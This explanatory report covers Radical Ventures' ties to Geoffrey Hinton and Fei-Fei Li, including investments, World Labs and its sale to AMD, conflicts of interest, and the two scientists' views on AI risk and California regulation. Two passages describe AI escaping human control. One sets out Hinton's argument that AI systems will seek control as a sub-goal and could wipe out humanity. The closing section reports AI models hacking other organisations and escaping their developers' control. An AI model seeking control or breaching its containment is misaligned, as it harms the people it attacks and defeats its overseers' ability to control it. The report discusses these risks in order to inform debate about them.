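# Radical Ventures' relationships with Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li

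## Radical Ventures and Geoffrey Hinton's stake in it

Radical Ventures is a Toronto venture capital firm that invests only in artificial intelligence companies. Jordan Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen started it in 2017 with Benji Sucher and Maks Volkovs. All four came from Layer 6, a Toronto company that made prediction software for banks. Jacobs and Poutanen had spun Layer 6 out of an earlier venture in 2016, according to Innovations of the World, and TD Bank bought it in January 2018. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent researchers in AI, has since invested in Radical, and another, Fei-Fei Li, works with the firm as a Scientific Partner.

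Jacobs explained the decision to start a fund at a public event in Toronto in October 2023, according to a machine transcript, Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*. In 2017, Layer 6 was raising money and weighing offers when its founders read an early copy of the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. They decided to sell the company and start a fund to back businesses that would use transformers. They expected the design to take five years to spread beyond Google, and by Jacobs's count they made the decision five years and two weeks before ChatGPT came out. His account flatters the founders, and he gave it six years after the decision. The firm's own release for its second fund, Radical Ventures (2019), gives a plainer explanation that doesn't mention transformers, though both could be true. It says the founders wanted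 to pool their own technology investments with money from a small group of outsiders.

### How a venture fund works

A firm like Radical invests mostly other people's money. It sets up a fund, usually as a limited partnership, and each backer, called a limited partner, promises a sum. The general partner, an entity that the firm's people control, chooses the companies, negotiates the terms and calls in the promised money as deals come up. When a company in the fund goes public or is sold, the limited partners receive the proceeds, minus the firm's yearly fee and its share of the profit, customarily about a fifth. The largest limited partners in Radical's US$350 million fund of 2019 were two Canadian pension investors (the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and PSP Investments), the holding company Wittington Investments, and TD, the bank that had bought Layer 6 the year before.

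"Limited" refers to liability, meaning that a limited partner can lose no more than they put in. In return, under partnership law, they are commonly expected to stay out of running the business. They decide whether to join each fund, receive reports, and vote on a few matters listed in the partnership agreement, such as extending the fund's life or removing a manager for misconduct. Big institutions can often negotiate extras, such as a seat on a committee that reviews conflicts of interest. But a limited partner does not pick the companies, and ordinarily has no veto over them and no say in the conditions attached to the money. They may offer an opinion, but the general partner is free to ignore it.

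### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Li is a computer scientist at Stanford who works on computer vision. They met when she was a graduate student, but their work became closely linked in 2012 through a contest that Jacobs called AI's "big bang moment" when he hosted them on stage in 2023.

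Li supplied the data. In 2007, in her first year as an assistant professor at Princeton, she began to build ImageNet, a collection of internet pictures, each labelled with what it shows. A mentor advised her to drop the idea, and she had no funding for it. Three years later she and her students had 15 million images in 22,000 categories. At about the same time, Hinton's group in Toronto was making a collection of 60,000 images in ten categories. Few people noticed ImageNet, so from 2010 Li's team ran a yearly contest on a smaller set of about a million images in 1,000 categories. Contestants trained their programs on labelled pictures, and the organisers then counted how often each program got the object wrong in pictures they had held back.

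Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network that became known as AlexNet (National Academies, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). Sutskever had seen that the lab's methods ought to win. Krizhevsky was not much interested, and agreed to try only after Sutskever had shrunk and prepared all the images for him. According to figures recalled on stage, AlexNet cut the best error rate from about 26% the year before to 15.3%. Researchers had spent years tuning the older techniques, so a fall of that size was hard to dismiss, though some people in the room where Li's team announced the result attacked the dataset. Hinton had foreseen this and had phoned a leading computer vision researcher beforehand to get him to agree that a win on ImageNet would count. Within about a year, Hinton said, the fiercest critics of neural networks were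 building them. Google bought the small company that he and the two students formed, and he worked at Google until May 2023.

Radical's founders came from the same Toronto circle. Volkovs had been in Hinton's group, according to Jacobs. Poutanen took a master's degree at the university in the late 1990s and wanted to study with Hinton, but a professor warned him that neural networks were a dead end.

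### Hinton's ties to the firm and its companies

The oldest formal tie is the Vector Institute, a not-for-profit AI research institute in Toronto. According to a University of Toronto biography of Jacobs, he devised the concept with Poutanen and Hinton. They founded it in 2017 with several of the university's machine learning professors and Ed Clark, a former chief executive of TD, who became Vector's chairman. Clark joined Radical as a partner in 2019. Three of Hinton's co-founders at Vector therefore became partners at Radical, which is a strong personal connection but doesn't give Hinton a position at the firm.

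The evidence for Hinton's investment in Radical Ventures comes from the firm itself, which has called him an investor at least three times. In late 2022 it published an interview with Hinton from NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference, and noted in passing that he "is an investor in Radical Ventures". Brindle's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview by one of the firm's partners from May 2023, the week Hinton's departure from Google became news, contains the same phrase. Jacobs closed the Toronto event that October by thanking both guests as friends, and called Li "a partner" and Hinton "an investor". None of these statements includes the date or amount of the investment, or specifies exactly what Hinton invested in. He is probably a limited partner in one or more of the funds, since individuals normally invest in a venture firm that way, but the words would also fit a share in the management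 company.

Hinton has also invested his own money in companies that Radical backed, according to the companies' own announcements. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, announced a US$83.5 million round on 8 June 2021. The release, reprinted by Private Capital Journal (2021), lists Radical among the participating firms and Hinton and Li among the individuals. Torys, the law firm that acted for Radical, gives the same names in *Waabi launches to build a pathway to commercially viable, scalable autonomous driving* (2021). Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, announced a $40 million round on 7 September 2021. Its release, also reprinted by Private Capital Journal (2021), lists "returning investor Radical Ventures" as well as Hinton and Li.

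"Returning" means that Radical had already invested in Cohere before this round, not that it brought Hinton in. The University of Toronto's *AI startup Cohere raises US$40-million for natural language software* notes that two of Cohere's three founders, Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, had worked with him at Google, so he hardly needed Radical to introduce him. Radical's own post on the round, Jacobs's *Cohere raises $40 million Series A financing to make NLP safe*, lists Hinton under "other investors" and calls him "our friend" when quoting him. Cohere still named him as a backer when it announced a later round of $270 million.

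Radical took part again in Waabi's next round, which raised another $200 million (Waabi, 2024). Hinton praised the company and its founder, Raquel Urtasun, in the announcement, but he is not named among the investors. The list ends with "and others", so it is unclear whether he invested again.

More recently, Radical and Hinton also both invested in World Labs and Discovery Loop. In September 2024 Radical co-led a US$230 million investment in World Labs, the company Li co-founded, and *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises US$230M* (Hemmadi, 2024) lists Hinton among the other backers. On 2 December 2026 Discovery Loop, a company building AI for science and engineering, announced a first round of $1.2 billion led by Radical and Khosla Ventures. Its chief executive, Jeff Dean, thanked more than 200 individual investors, including Hinton and Li, in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Dean had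 been Google's chief scientist and a long-standing collaborator of Hinton's. A year before the announcement, Jacobs moderated a conversation between Dean and Hinton at NeurIPS, which he wrote up in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*.

The overlap comes to four companies in five years, but it is weak evidence that either Hinton or Radical steers the other. Hinton had his own connections to the people behind each company: former colleagues at Google, Urtasun, who was a fellow Toronto professor, and Li. The announcements list him as an individual, separately from the firm. The overlap does show that he stands to gain directly from some of these companies, and perhaps again through Radical if the fund he is in holds them.

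### Investor or adviser

Several online directories go further and give Hinton a role at the firm. Odin's *Radical Ventures* calls him "an LP [limited partner] and advisor", but it also misnames Radical's co-founder, Jordan Jacobs, as "Jordan Fudge". Altss calls Hinton a "Scientific Partner", the title that Radical's own blog gives to Li. Both directories are second-hand sources, and mistakes like these make them of little use.

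Neither Radical nor Hinton appears to have said that he has a formal role at the firm. This is some evidence that he doesn't have one, because the firm does announce its advisers. Its 2019 release named Dominic Barton, a former head of the consultancy McKinsey, as Senior Advisor, and Poutanen and Volkovs as advisers to the new fund, but it mentioned Hinton only as a co-founder of Vector. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, the firm had every reason to mention any formal role he held. Brindle, in *Geoffrey Hinton on his Nobel Prize*, called him "our friend", while an item further down the same page described Li as "Radical Scientific Partner".

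Hinton's work for CuspAI is an example of a declared role. CuspAI is a British company that uses AI to design new materials, such as ones that capture carbon dioxide. On 18 June 2024 it announced its first $30 million of funding and Hinton's appointment to its advisory board. Bloomberg's *AI Legend Geoffrey Hinton to Advise UK Green Materials Startup* (2024) remarked that he had been "selective in who he advises" since leaving Google. In a statement carried by Hogg (2024), in *The 'Godfather of AI' quit Google a year ago*, Hinton said that AI would cause some of humanity's coming problems and could solve others, and that CuspAI had impressed him. Kahn (2025), in *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI 'godfathers'*, listed him among the board's members in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) still listed him that September. The 2024 coverage does not name Radical among CuspAI's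 investors, so the appointment does not give Hinton an indirect role at Radical.

Hinton is also Chief Scientific Advisor at the Vector Institute, according to its *Geoffrey Hinton* page. This may cause some of the confusion, since Vector and Radical share founders and the directories conflate the two.

Hinton may still advise the firm informally. Jacobs told the Toronto audience that he has such conversations with Hinton and Li in private, and he presumably asks Hinton about neural networks now and then. But occasional opinions from a friend who has money in the fund don't amount to an advisory post, which carries a title and duties. The current evidence supports calling Hinton an investor but not an adviser.

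The size of Hinton's stake, the date he acquired it and the funds he is in are not public. VCBeast, another directory and so only a lead, lists vehicles from Radical's filings with the US securities regulator that were formed in 2019, 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a further one that made its first sale in 2022. It reports that the filings name no limited partners. Radical's small first fund, from 2017, predates all of these and had a handful of outside investors. A personal investment could have been a noticeable share of that fund, but would probably be a very small share of the later ones, whose investors include pension funds and banks. No known document gives Hinton a vote on investments or a seat on a committee, and an ordinary limited partner would have no say over individual deals.

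## Fei-Fei Li as Radical's partner and as a founder it backed

Like Hinton, Li started as an investor in Radical, but her involvement went further. In 2023 she became a Scientific Partner, Radical's title for a researcher who works with the firm and its founders while keeping another main job. The next year she co-founded World Labs, and Radical invested in it.

### From investor to Scientific Partner

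By the time she joined, Li had known Jacobs and his team for years. She wrote on the firm's blog that over the previous two years she had worked closely with several of the founders Radical backs. She had also invested in the firm's latest fund and in companies in its portfolio, including Cohere and Waabi. At the Radical AI Founders Masterclass, a yearly programme that teaches AI researchers to build companies, she had described her experience to hundreds of researchers and entrepreneurs.

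Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Radical Ventures adds AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li as scientific partner* that the fund was Radical's third, of US$550 million, and that the firm was still raising it in February 2023. Li's investment in Radical is therefore better documented than Hinton's, because the fund and roughly when she joined it are known, though not how much she invested. Li had also co-founded a health company, Dawnlight. Neither her statement nor Hemmadi's report mentions it, so it is unclear whether Radical had backed one of her companies before World Labs.

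Li gave two reasons for joining Radical. The first was its network among the world's AI researchers and founders, which she said made it "a different kind of VC". The second was responsibility. She wrote that "machine values are simply human values", meaning that AI reflects the people who make and use it. She also praised the firm's commitment to building the technology thoughtfully, but did not say what this commitment consisted of. As a new partner writing on the firm's own blog, she was unlikely to criticise it, so her statement is better evidence of her motives than of how Radical chooses its investments.

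Li said in a statement that she would work with Radical's founders and help them build companies on new research. She would stay full-time at Stanford, where she was a professor and co-director of the Human-Centered AI Institute, and she assured her students that she wasn't leaving. She didn't mention a vote on investments, a salary or a share of the firm's profits in the statement. Venture firms also use "partner" for the people who choose the investments, but the duties Li described are closer to an adviser's.

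Li had combined university and business posts before. She was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud from January 2017 to September 2018, while on sabbatical, and spent two years on Twitter's board before the company went private. Hemmadi noted that Radical was adding partners while it raised the new fund, and that in January it had named Barton, its former Senior Advisor, and Aaron Rosenberg, who ran strategy and operations at DeepMind. Radical probably chose this moment to appoint Li partly because a famous scientist helps a firm attract both investors and founders.

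### What World Labs builds

Li started World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner, all specialists in computer vision and graphics. The company builds world models, which are AI systems that generate and simulate three-dimensional scenes. Large language models learn from text by predicting the next word, while world models learn from material such as video, which shows how things look from different sides and how they move. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, gives the example of a ball bouncing. He quotes Li's argument that language alone is not enough, because the universe is made of "real things" and not words.

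World Labs planned to base its models on the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI'*. Radical's founders had bet on this design in 2017, though by 2024 most of the AI industry was using it.

The company's first product, Marble, came out in late 2025. A user gives it text, a picture, a video or a rough 3D layout, and it generates a scene to move around in. World Labs describes these scenes as "persistent", meaning that if the user looks away from a table and back, the same table should still be there. Programs that generate ordinary video often fail at this because they produce a series of flat images and can lose information about whatever has left the frame.

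*Introducing World Labs*, Radical Ventures' post about the launch, lists artists, designers, developers and engineers as the first intended users. Robots, which came later, can practise in a simulated kitchen thousands of times without breaking anything, and simulated scenes are much easier to vary than a real room. By July 2026 World Labs had acquired the company SceniX, and Li was presenting simulation as a way to advance robotics.

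### Funding

Radical wrote in its launch post that it had been a partner in World Labs "since it began". Press reports from before the launch support this. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Li had raised a seed round, a company's first outside investment, from investors including Radical and the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July the Financial Times reported a second round, of about $100 million, which valued the company at more than $1 billion.

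World Labs launched publicly that September and announced that it had raised $230 million. The Decoder describes this as a single first round, but given the earlier reports, it is more likely the total of several. The investors included Radical, the large venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and New Enterprise Associates, and the investment arms of the chip companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Hinton also invested personally. The public accounts do not include the amount Radical contributed.

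In February 2026, World Labs raised a much larger round of $1 billion, including $200 million from the design software company Autodesk, according to The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"*. Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD also invested. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on its investment, adds Emerson Collective, Fidelity and the Singaporean internet company Sea, "among others".

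It is not clear whether Radical was one of the others. World Labs lists Radical as an investor, but the list covers all its funding rounds together. A company that raises money usually issues new shares, which reduces the percentage held by any existing investor who doesn't buy some. Radical's share of World Labs therefore probably fell in 2026 unless it put in more money.

### The sale to AMD

On 28 September 2026 AMD, which designs chips for training and running AI models, agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD stock. AMD's venture arm had already invested in World Labs twice, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026), and the two companies had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD chips. Li described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as a great friend and an early investor.

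World Labs (2026) described the sale as a way to grow faster and get closer to the hardware. Li wrote that without a focused effort on hardware, AI is "hobbled in efficiency". AMD wanted researchers working on new kinds of models so it could learn what future chips will have to do. Li became an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Su. Johnson and Mildenhall moved with her to help lead the team, which will continue its own model research, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

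AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed its purchase of World Labs, and its filing with the US securities regulator dates the completion to 13 November, as Kwon (2026) reports in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to the owners of World Labs.

News coverage of the deal does not give the size of Radical's stake. Each 1% of World Labs at the time of the sale was worth about 150,000 AMD shares, or roughly $82 million at the agreed price. A stake of just under 7% would have been worth US$550 million, the size of the fund that Li had joined in 2023.

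Nvidia, for example, received 437,338 AMD shares, including those of its investment subsidiary, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). That is about 2.9% of the total, or some $240 million at the agreed price. The figure comes from an AMD filing in late November that allowed the former owners of World Labs to resell their shares. Such filings normally name the holders, so it may also list Radical's shares.

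Radical's return also depends on what happens to its AMD shares, because the sale paid investors in shares rather than cash. AMD's share price was falling when the company made the filing. A venture fund in this position can sell the shares and pass the money on to its limited partners, or give them the shares directly.

### The conflict of interest

When Radical announced its investment in World Labs in September 2024, it called Li "Radical Scientific Partner" in the same sentence that named her as the company's founder. It used the title again the following month. She was therefore working with Radical while running a company it had invested in, and these two roles can conflict.

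The clearest conflict is over price. In a funding round, a founder wants to sell shares for as much as possible, with few conditions. The limited partners, whose money the firm is investing, want the opposite. A founder who also works with the firm may know how much it is willing to pay, and her colleagues there may find it hard to bargain with her or turn her down. In this case they were also friends. Radical's launch post calls Li "my great friend".

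Li probably also had money in the fund, which in theory gave her a reason to care about its returns. But if that fund had invested in World Labs, her share of the fund's profit would have been tiny compared with her founder's stake, so it would hardly have changed her incentives.

A less obvious problem is that Li's job was to help the founders of Radical's other companies, who might have told her about products or plans useful to World Labs. Waabi, for example, trains and tests its self-driving software in a simulated world, which is similar to what World Labs builds. The sale created another potential conflict, between Li and all of World Labs' investors, because a founder may accept a lower price than the other shareholders want if the buyer is also offering them a senior job. There is no public evidence that Li or Radical acted improperly in any of these ways.

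Venture firms have standard ways of handling such conflicts. They disclose the connection to their limited partners and to the other investors in the round. The person with the conflict takes no part in the decision and ideally doesn't see the firm's papers on it. For bigger conflicts, a committee of limited partners may have to approve the deal. It also helps if an outside investor negotiates the price.

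Radical publicly disclosed both of Li's roles in its post, but did not mention whether she recused herself or whether the limited partners reviewed the investment. This omission is only weak evidence that there were no such safeguards, because firms usually put their conflict rules in private agreements with limited partners and are unlikely to explain them in a blog post celebrating an investment.

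The other investors in World Labs are more reassuring. Andreessen Horowitz invested from the seed round, and New Enterprise Associates had joined by September. Investors in the same round normally pay the same price per share, so Radical is unlikely to have overpaid as a favour to Li unless these firms overpaid too. The deal also seems to have worked out well for Radical's limited partners. The company's value rose from just over $1 billion in July 2024 to $8.2 billion at the sale, although each early share gained less than that because later rounds added new shares. Li's position at the firm may even have helped Radical get into an early round that many investors would have wanted to join. But Radical would still have needed rules on what Li could see, to protect the confidential plans of its other companies.

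### Generalist AI and Li's current status

Li and Radical kept investing in the same companies. In June 2026 Radical led a funding round for Generalist AI, which builds AI models that control robots, and Li also invested. Generalist was both a possible customer and a possible competitor of World Labs, which was working on robot simulation by then. Li and Radical invested together again in December, in Discovery Loop, a few weeks after Li moved to AMD.

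It is unclear whether Li is still a Scientific Partner. Radical Ventures' website profile of her, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li*, still gave her that title in March 2026, but it didn't mention World Labs, which she had been running for about two years. Radical had evidently not kept the profile up to date, so the title may be out of date too.

Li's new job at AMD makes it harder for her to remain a Scientific Partner at Radical. Large public companies usually require senior executives to get approval for outside positions. AMD also sells chips to AI companies and invests in some of them, so Li could be advising a founder who is negotiating with her employer. She may have given up the title or kept it in a reduced form. The evidence supports calling her a Scientific Partner from February 2023 until at least October 2024, and probably until the spring of 2026.

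## What Hinton and Li said about AI risk at Radical's events

Radical published an interview with Hinton in May 2023, the week he began warning the press that AI might one day take control from people. The interviewer, Aaron Brindle, Radical's partner for public affairs, first raised the use of AI against cancer, diabetes and climate change. Hinton called progress on such uses wonderful and said he "would hate to see them slowed down".

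Brindle then asked whether this research should stop. Hinton thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect a deliberate slowdown, because the benefits were large and countries were competing. But he wanted efforts "on a comparable scale" to understand and prevent bad outcomes. He had focused on the risk of digital intelligences taking over, and wished he had sensible advice on how to prevent it. Brindle's questions made AI easy to defend, since hardly anyone was proposing to stop cancer research. Hinton was asking for more than the friendly tone suggests. If "comparable" refers to money and people, probably no large AI company was making such an effort in 2023.

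In the interview, Hinton also explained why he changed his mind about the danger. He had been looking for a way to run neural networks on analog hardware, which uses much less energy than digital chips. Each analog device behaves slightly differently, so a network has to learn to work with its own hardware. He tried a learning method designed for this, the forward-forward algorithm, but at larger scale it did not work nearly as well as backpropagation, the standard method. He had assumed for fifty years that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them, but he now suspected that digital networks might already be better than brains, because identical copies can share what they learn.

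### The Toronto conversation

Hinton and Li first appeared on stage together on 4 October 2023 at the MaRS Discovery District in Toronto. Radical organised the event and the university hosted it, with the Vector Institute, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute and Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute as partners. Jacobs, who moderated, put the audience at about 300 in the room and 6,000 online.

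The conversation opened that year's four-week Masterclass, the third. Hinton and Li were discussing risk with people who might soon be running AI companies. Later speakers included Nick Frosst of Cohere and Daphne Koller, founder of the biotechnology company Insitro. Stanford HAI's *Geoffrey Hinton in Conversation with Fei-Fei Li* (2023), the notice for a screening on the Stanford campus, advertised advice on building start-ups. Radical AI Founders' *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li in conversation*, the firm's own notice, put ethics and the effects on society first.

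Jacobs said that Hinton had left Google largely so he could talk freely about AI. Hinton replied that this was the media's version, and that he had left because he was old and tired and wanted to watch Netflix. He added that leaving also meant he no longer had to worry about how Google would respond to what he said.

### Hinton's argument

According to Coconote, Hinton began his argument with how large models learn. A company can run thousands of copies of one model and give each copy different data. Each copy uses its data to work out a gradient, a list of small changes to its connection strengths that would improve its answers. The copies then pool their gradients, so each one learns from all the data. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who each read a different book and afterwards all know what is in every book.

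People have to share knowledge through language. A listener works out how to change their own brain so that they might have said the same thing, and a sentence carries only a few hundred bits. Copies of a model with a trillion connections can share a trillion numbers, which is more than a billion times as much even at one bit per number. The difference in useful knowledge is smaller, because a good sentence can sum up years of work. But Hinton only needed the weaker claim that digital systems can pool experience on a scale that people can't, and companies were already training models this way. Hinton said that when he realised this, he thought "we're history".

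He also answered the old objection that a neural network needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from a few. He said the critics were comparing a university student with a network that starts from random connections. A fairer test is to give a completely new task to a model that has already learned from a huge amount of data, and such models need few examples to learn it.

Hinton also argued that a system has to set itself sub-goals to carry out a big task, just as someone who wants to go to Europe must first get to the airport. Getting more control is a useful sub-goal for almost any task, so he expected any system that can form sub-goals to seek control. If it is much more intelligent than people, they won't be able to stop it. He thought the only solution was to find a way to keep it from ever wanting control. If that fails, humanity could be wiped out, which is what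 he meant by existential risk.

Hinton told the audience not to take him too seriously, because the argument rests on many hypotheses. The weakest is probably that a system will seek control because control would be useful. A well-trained system could recognise this and still stay within limits. Hinton allowed for this possibility, saying that AI systems need not be nasty and competitive because they did not evolve. They also have no reason to fear death, since anyone who has stored their connection strengths can run them again on other hardware. He was less reassured by Elon Musk's belief that AI would keep people around because they make the world more interesting.

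### Li's reply

Li thought this argument left out what people would do, though she did not dispute its steps. She separated extinction from the risks she called catastrophic, and described extinction as an interesting question for academics and think tanks. Hinton answered that he had thought so too for many years, when he believed it was a long way off.

Li compared AI to nuclear weapons, which take uranium or plutonium, engineering and skilled people to build, as well as the theory of fission. She expected society to put up similar guardrails for AI, and said it had "a fighting chance of creating a future that's better", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI*. The comparison is only partly convincing. Training a leading model takes large numbers of scarce chips, which governments could monitor much as they monitor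 uranium, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

Li wanted immediate action on weapons, disinformation, jobs and the public sector's lack of computing power. Hinton had already raised the first three, and he and Li differed mainly in how hopeful they were. Li called for international cooperation on AI weapons and perhaps treaties. Hinton expected defence departments to build "battle robots" regardless, and thought rules would follow only after some terrible wars, as happened with chemical weapons. On disinformation, Li worried about the 2024 US election. She wanted new policy and more investment in digital authentication, technical ways of checking whether a picture or recording is genuine.

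Hinton thought AI would make the rich richer and leave many people without work, and that a basic income would not restore their dignity. Li agreed that dignity was the central issue, but thought AI could take over the tedious parts of jobs. A doctor at Stanford's hospital had thanked her for ChatGPT because a tool based on GPT summarised medical records, which gave him more time with patients.

Li added a fourth concern of her own, computing power. She said no American university could train a model like ChatGPT, and she thought all of them together couldn't either. Yet universities have unique data for research on cancer and climate change. She argued that without public investment, a few companies would keep control of AI.

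### Where they disagreed

Hinton said he completely agreed with Li that the other risks were more urgent, especially in 2024. Coconote's transcript is missing a word or two here, but the sense is clear. This was a limited concession, because the most urgent risk isn't always the worst one, and Hinton still said that existential risk was the one he was worried about.

Hinton and Li disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Hinton gave no date but no longer considered it remote. Li accepted that people should think about it, but did not want to suggest that machine overlords were coming tomorrow.

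This affected what each wanted politicians to hear. Li felt responsible for not exaggerating, especially to policymakers, and complained that they listened too much to big technology companies and "celebrity startups". Hinton was pleased that his warnings were getting through. Radical Ventures noted this in its account of the evening, along with his concern that AI could one day produce "superior intelligence", but did not mention his fear that such an intelligence might wipe people out.

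Jacobs also asked whether the models of the time had understanding and intelligence. Hinton said yes. Another speaker, presumably Li, said no, but the transcript doesn't label the speakers. Hinton later explained his view using GPT-4's answer to a puzzle about painting rooms. Hector Levesque, a former Toronto colleague who doubted that such models understand anything, had suggested the puzzle, and Hinton made it harder. Some rooms are white, some blue and some yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones. It could fail if the question said "change" instead of "fade", though Hinton pointed out that paint that changed colour might change back.

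Li said that tests of AI should measure its effects on society as well as its basic abilities, but she did not argue the opposite case. The dispute over whether AI truly understands anything matters less to existential risk than it might appear, since Hinton's argument requires only that a system can plan and act effectively.

Audience members also asked how to build AI responsibly. Li advised every start-up to write its own framework of values and to work with universities and civil society, and Jacobs mentioned a condition that Radical attaches to its investments. Li said regulation was most urgent where products reach people, in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. She preferred updating the existing rules for these industries over creating a new system.

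### California's SB 1047

The next summer, Li and Hinton took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a new system of the kind she had warned against. Developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test the models for severe dangers, take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes, and be able to shut the models down in an emergency. The bill defined a catastrophe as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024).

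Li published her objections on 6 August 2024 in a Fortune op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*. She argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, though no developer can foresee every use. She expected the bill's required "kill switch" to make programmers hesitate to build on open models that someone might shut down, and thought universities, which depend on open models, would suffer most. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

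Hinton signed a letter in support of the bill dated the next day, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). It calls SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Under the bill, companies would assess their own risks and need no licence or permission to train or release a model. The letter warns that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, perhaps within years. It also rejects some AI investors' claim that these dangers are science fiction. In September, Hinton signed a similar statement with current and former employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

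Most of the dangers in the letter fall under what Li, in Toronto, had called catastrophic risk, which she had agreed needed urgent action. Her disagreement with Hinton over the bill was therefore more about who should bear the legal duties than about extinction. Hinton wanted to put them on the companies that train the largest models, while Li would have put them on products and their uses.

Some of Li's objections were mistaken, or at least out of date. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has known her for years, replied in an open letter that the shutdown rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Lovely reports that Wiener had amended the bill to make this clear. Marcus added that the bill covered only specific severe harms and that a company able to spend $100 million on training was not small, and noted that Li had proposed no alternative for preventing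 mass-casualty attacks. Her concern about liability is stronger. A company that might be held liable for what others do with its model has a reason not to release it openly, and universities would then lose access to it.

Lovely also accused Li of repeating the arguments of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led the opposition to the bill. The op-ed didn't mention that the firm had recently invested in her company, World Labs. Lovely's article includes no reply from Li. Marcus assumed she had written in good faith.

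Readers should have been told about the investment. But it probably doesn't explain Li's position, because she had argued for regulating products and protecting university research in October 2023, before she started World Labs. She already worked with Radical by then, so she did have ties to venture capital. The bill posed little direct threat to World Labs, which was unlikely to spend $100 million of the $230 million it had raised on training one model.

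### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He considered it too broad and asked for a future bill focused on AI used in high-risk settings, which was close to what Li had recommended in Toronto. According to Fortune (2024), he also proposed a group of researchers led by Li to develop new guardrails.

Li wrote the group's report, which first came out in March 2025, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. California Compute, a website about the state's AI policy, credits the report with directly shaping Wiener's next bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the senator's office, also presents the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. Wiener had good reason to say so, since Governor Newsom had convened the group and would decide on the bill. Newsom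 later signed it.

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up a public computing cluster similar to what Li was asking for in 2023. The requirements for large developers are closer to what Hinton wanted, though lighter than those in SB 1047. Li's report therefore helped bring in some regulation of the companies that build the models, in addition to the rules on products that she had favoured.

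### Hinton's warnings since 2025

Radical re-released the Toronto discussion as a podcast when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, and in December 2025 it recorded his conversation with Jeff Dean. Radical described that conversation on its podcast, Radical Talks, as including reflections on "risks, and responsibilities", but Jacobs's list of highlights is mostly about history and hardware. The highlights closest to risk are the use of AI to design the chips that AI runs on and Dean's answer that Google does not regret publishing the transformer paper.

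Outside Radical's events, Hinton's public statements have become more forceful. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Wood (2026) reported in September that he had joined calls for a slowdown, in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl", Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Kennedy also reported that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was warning about the dangers of its own technology.

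This is a change from May 2023, when he told Radical that a deliberate slowdown was unrealistic, but it isn't a complete reversal. Calling a slowdown unrealistic is different from calling it bad. The progress he wanted to protect then was in helpful uses such as medicine, and someone can want that progress while wanting superintelligence delayed or never built.

On 13 October 2026 Hinton and about 400 other scientists published an open letter on containment, or keeping AI models out of systems they are not supposed to access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. The signatories warn that future incidents will be "far more damaging" without immediate changes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). In the short term, they want developers to keep models capable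 of hacking in strongly isolated environments, including ones with no internet connection. They also want an international body to set containment standards and record failures. The incidents fall on both sides of the distinction Li drew in 2023, since they were ordinary cyberattacks but also cases of AI escaping its developers' control.

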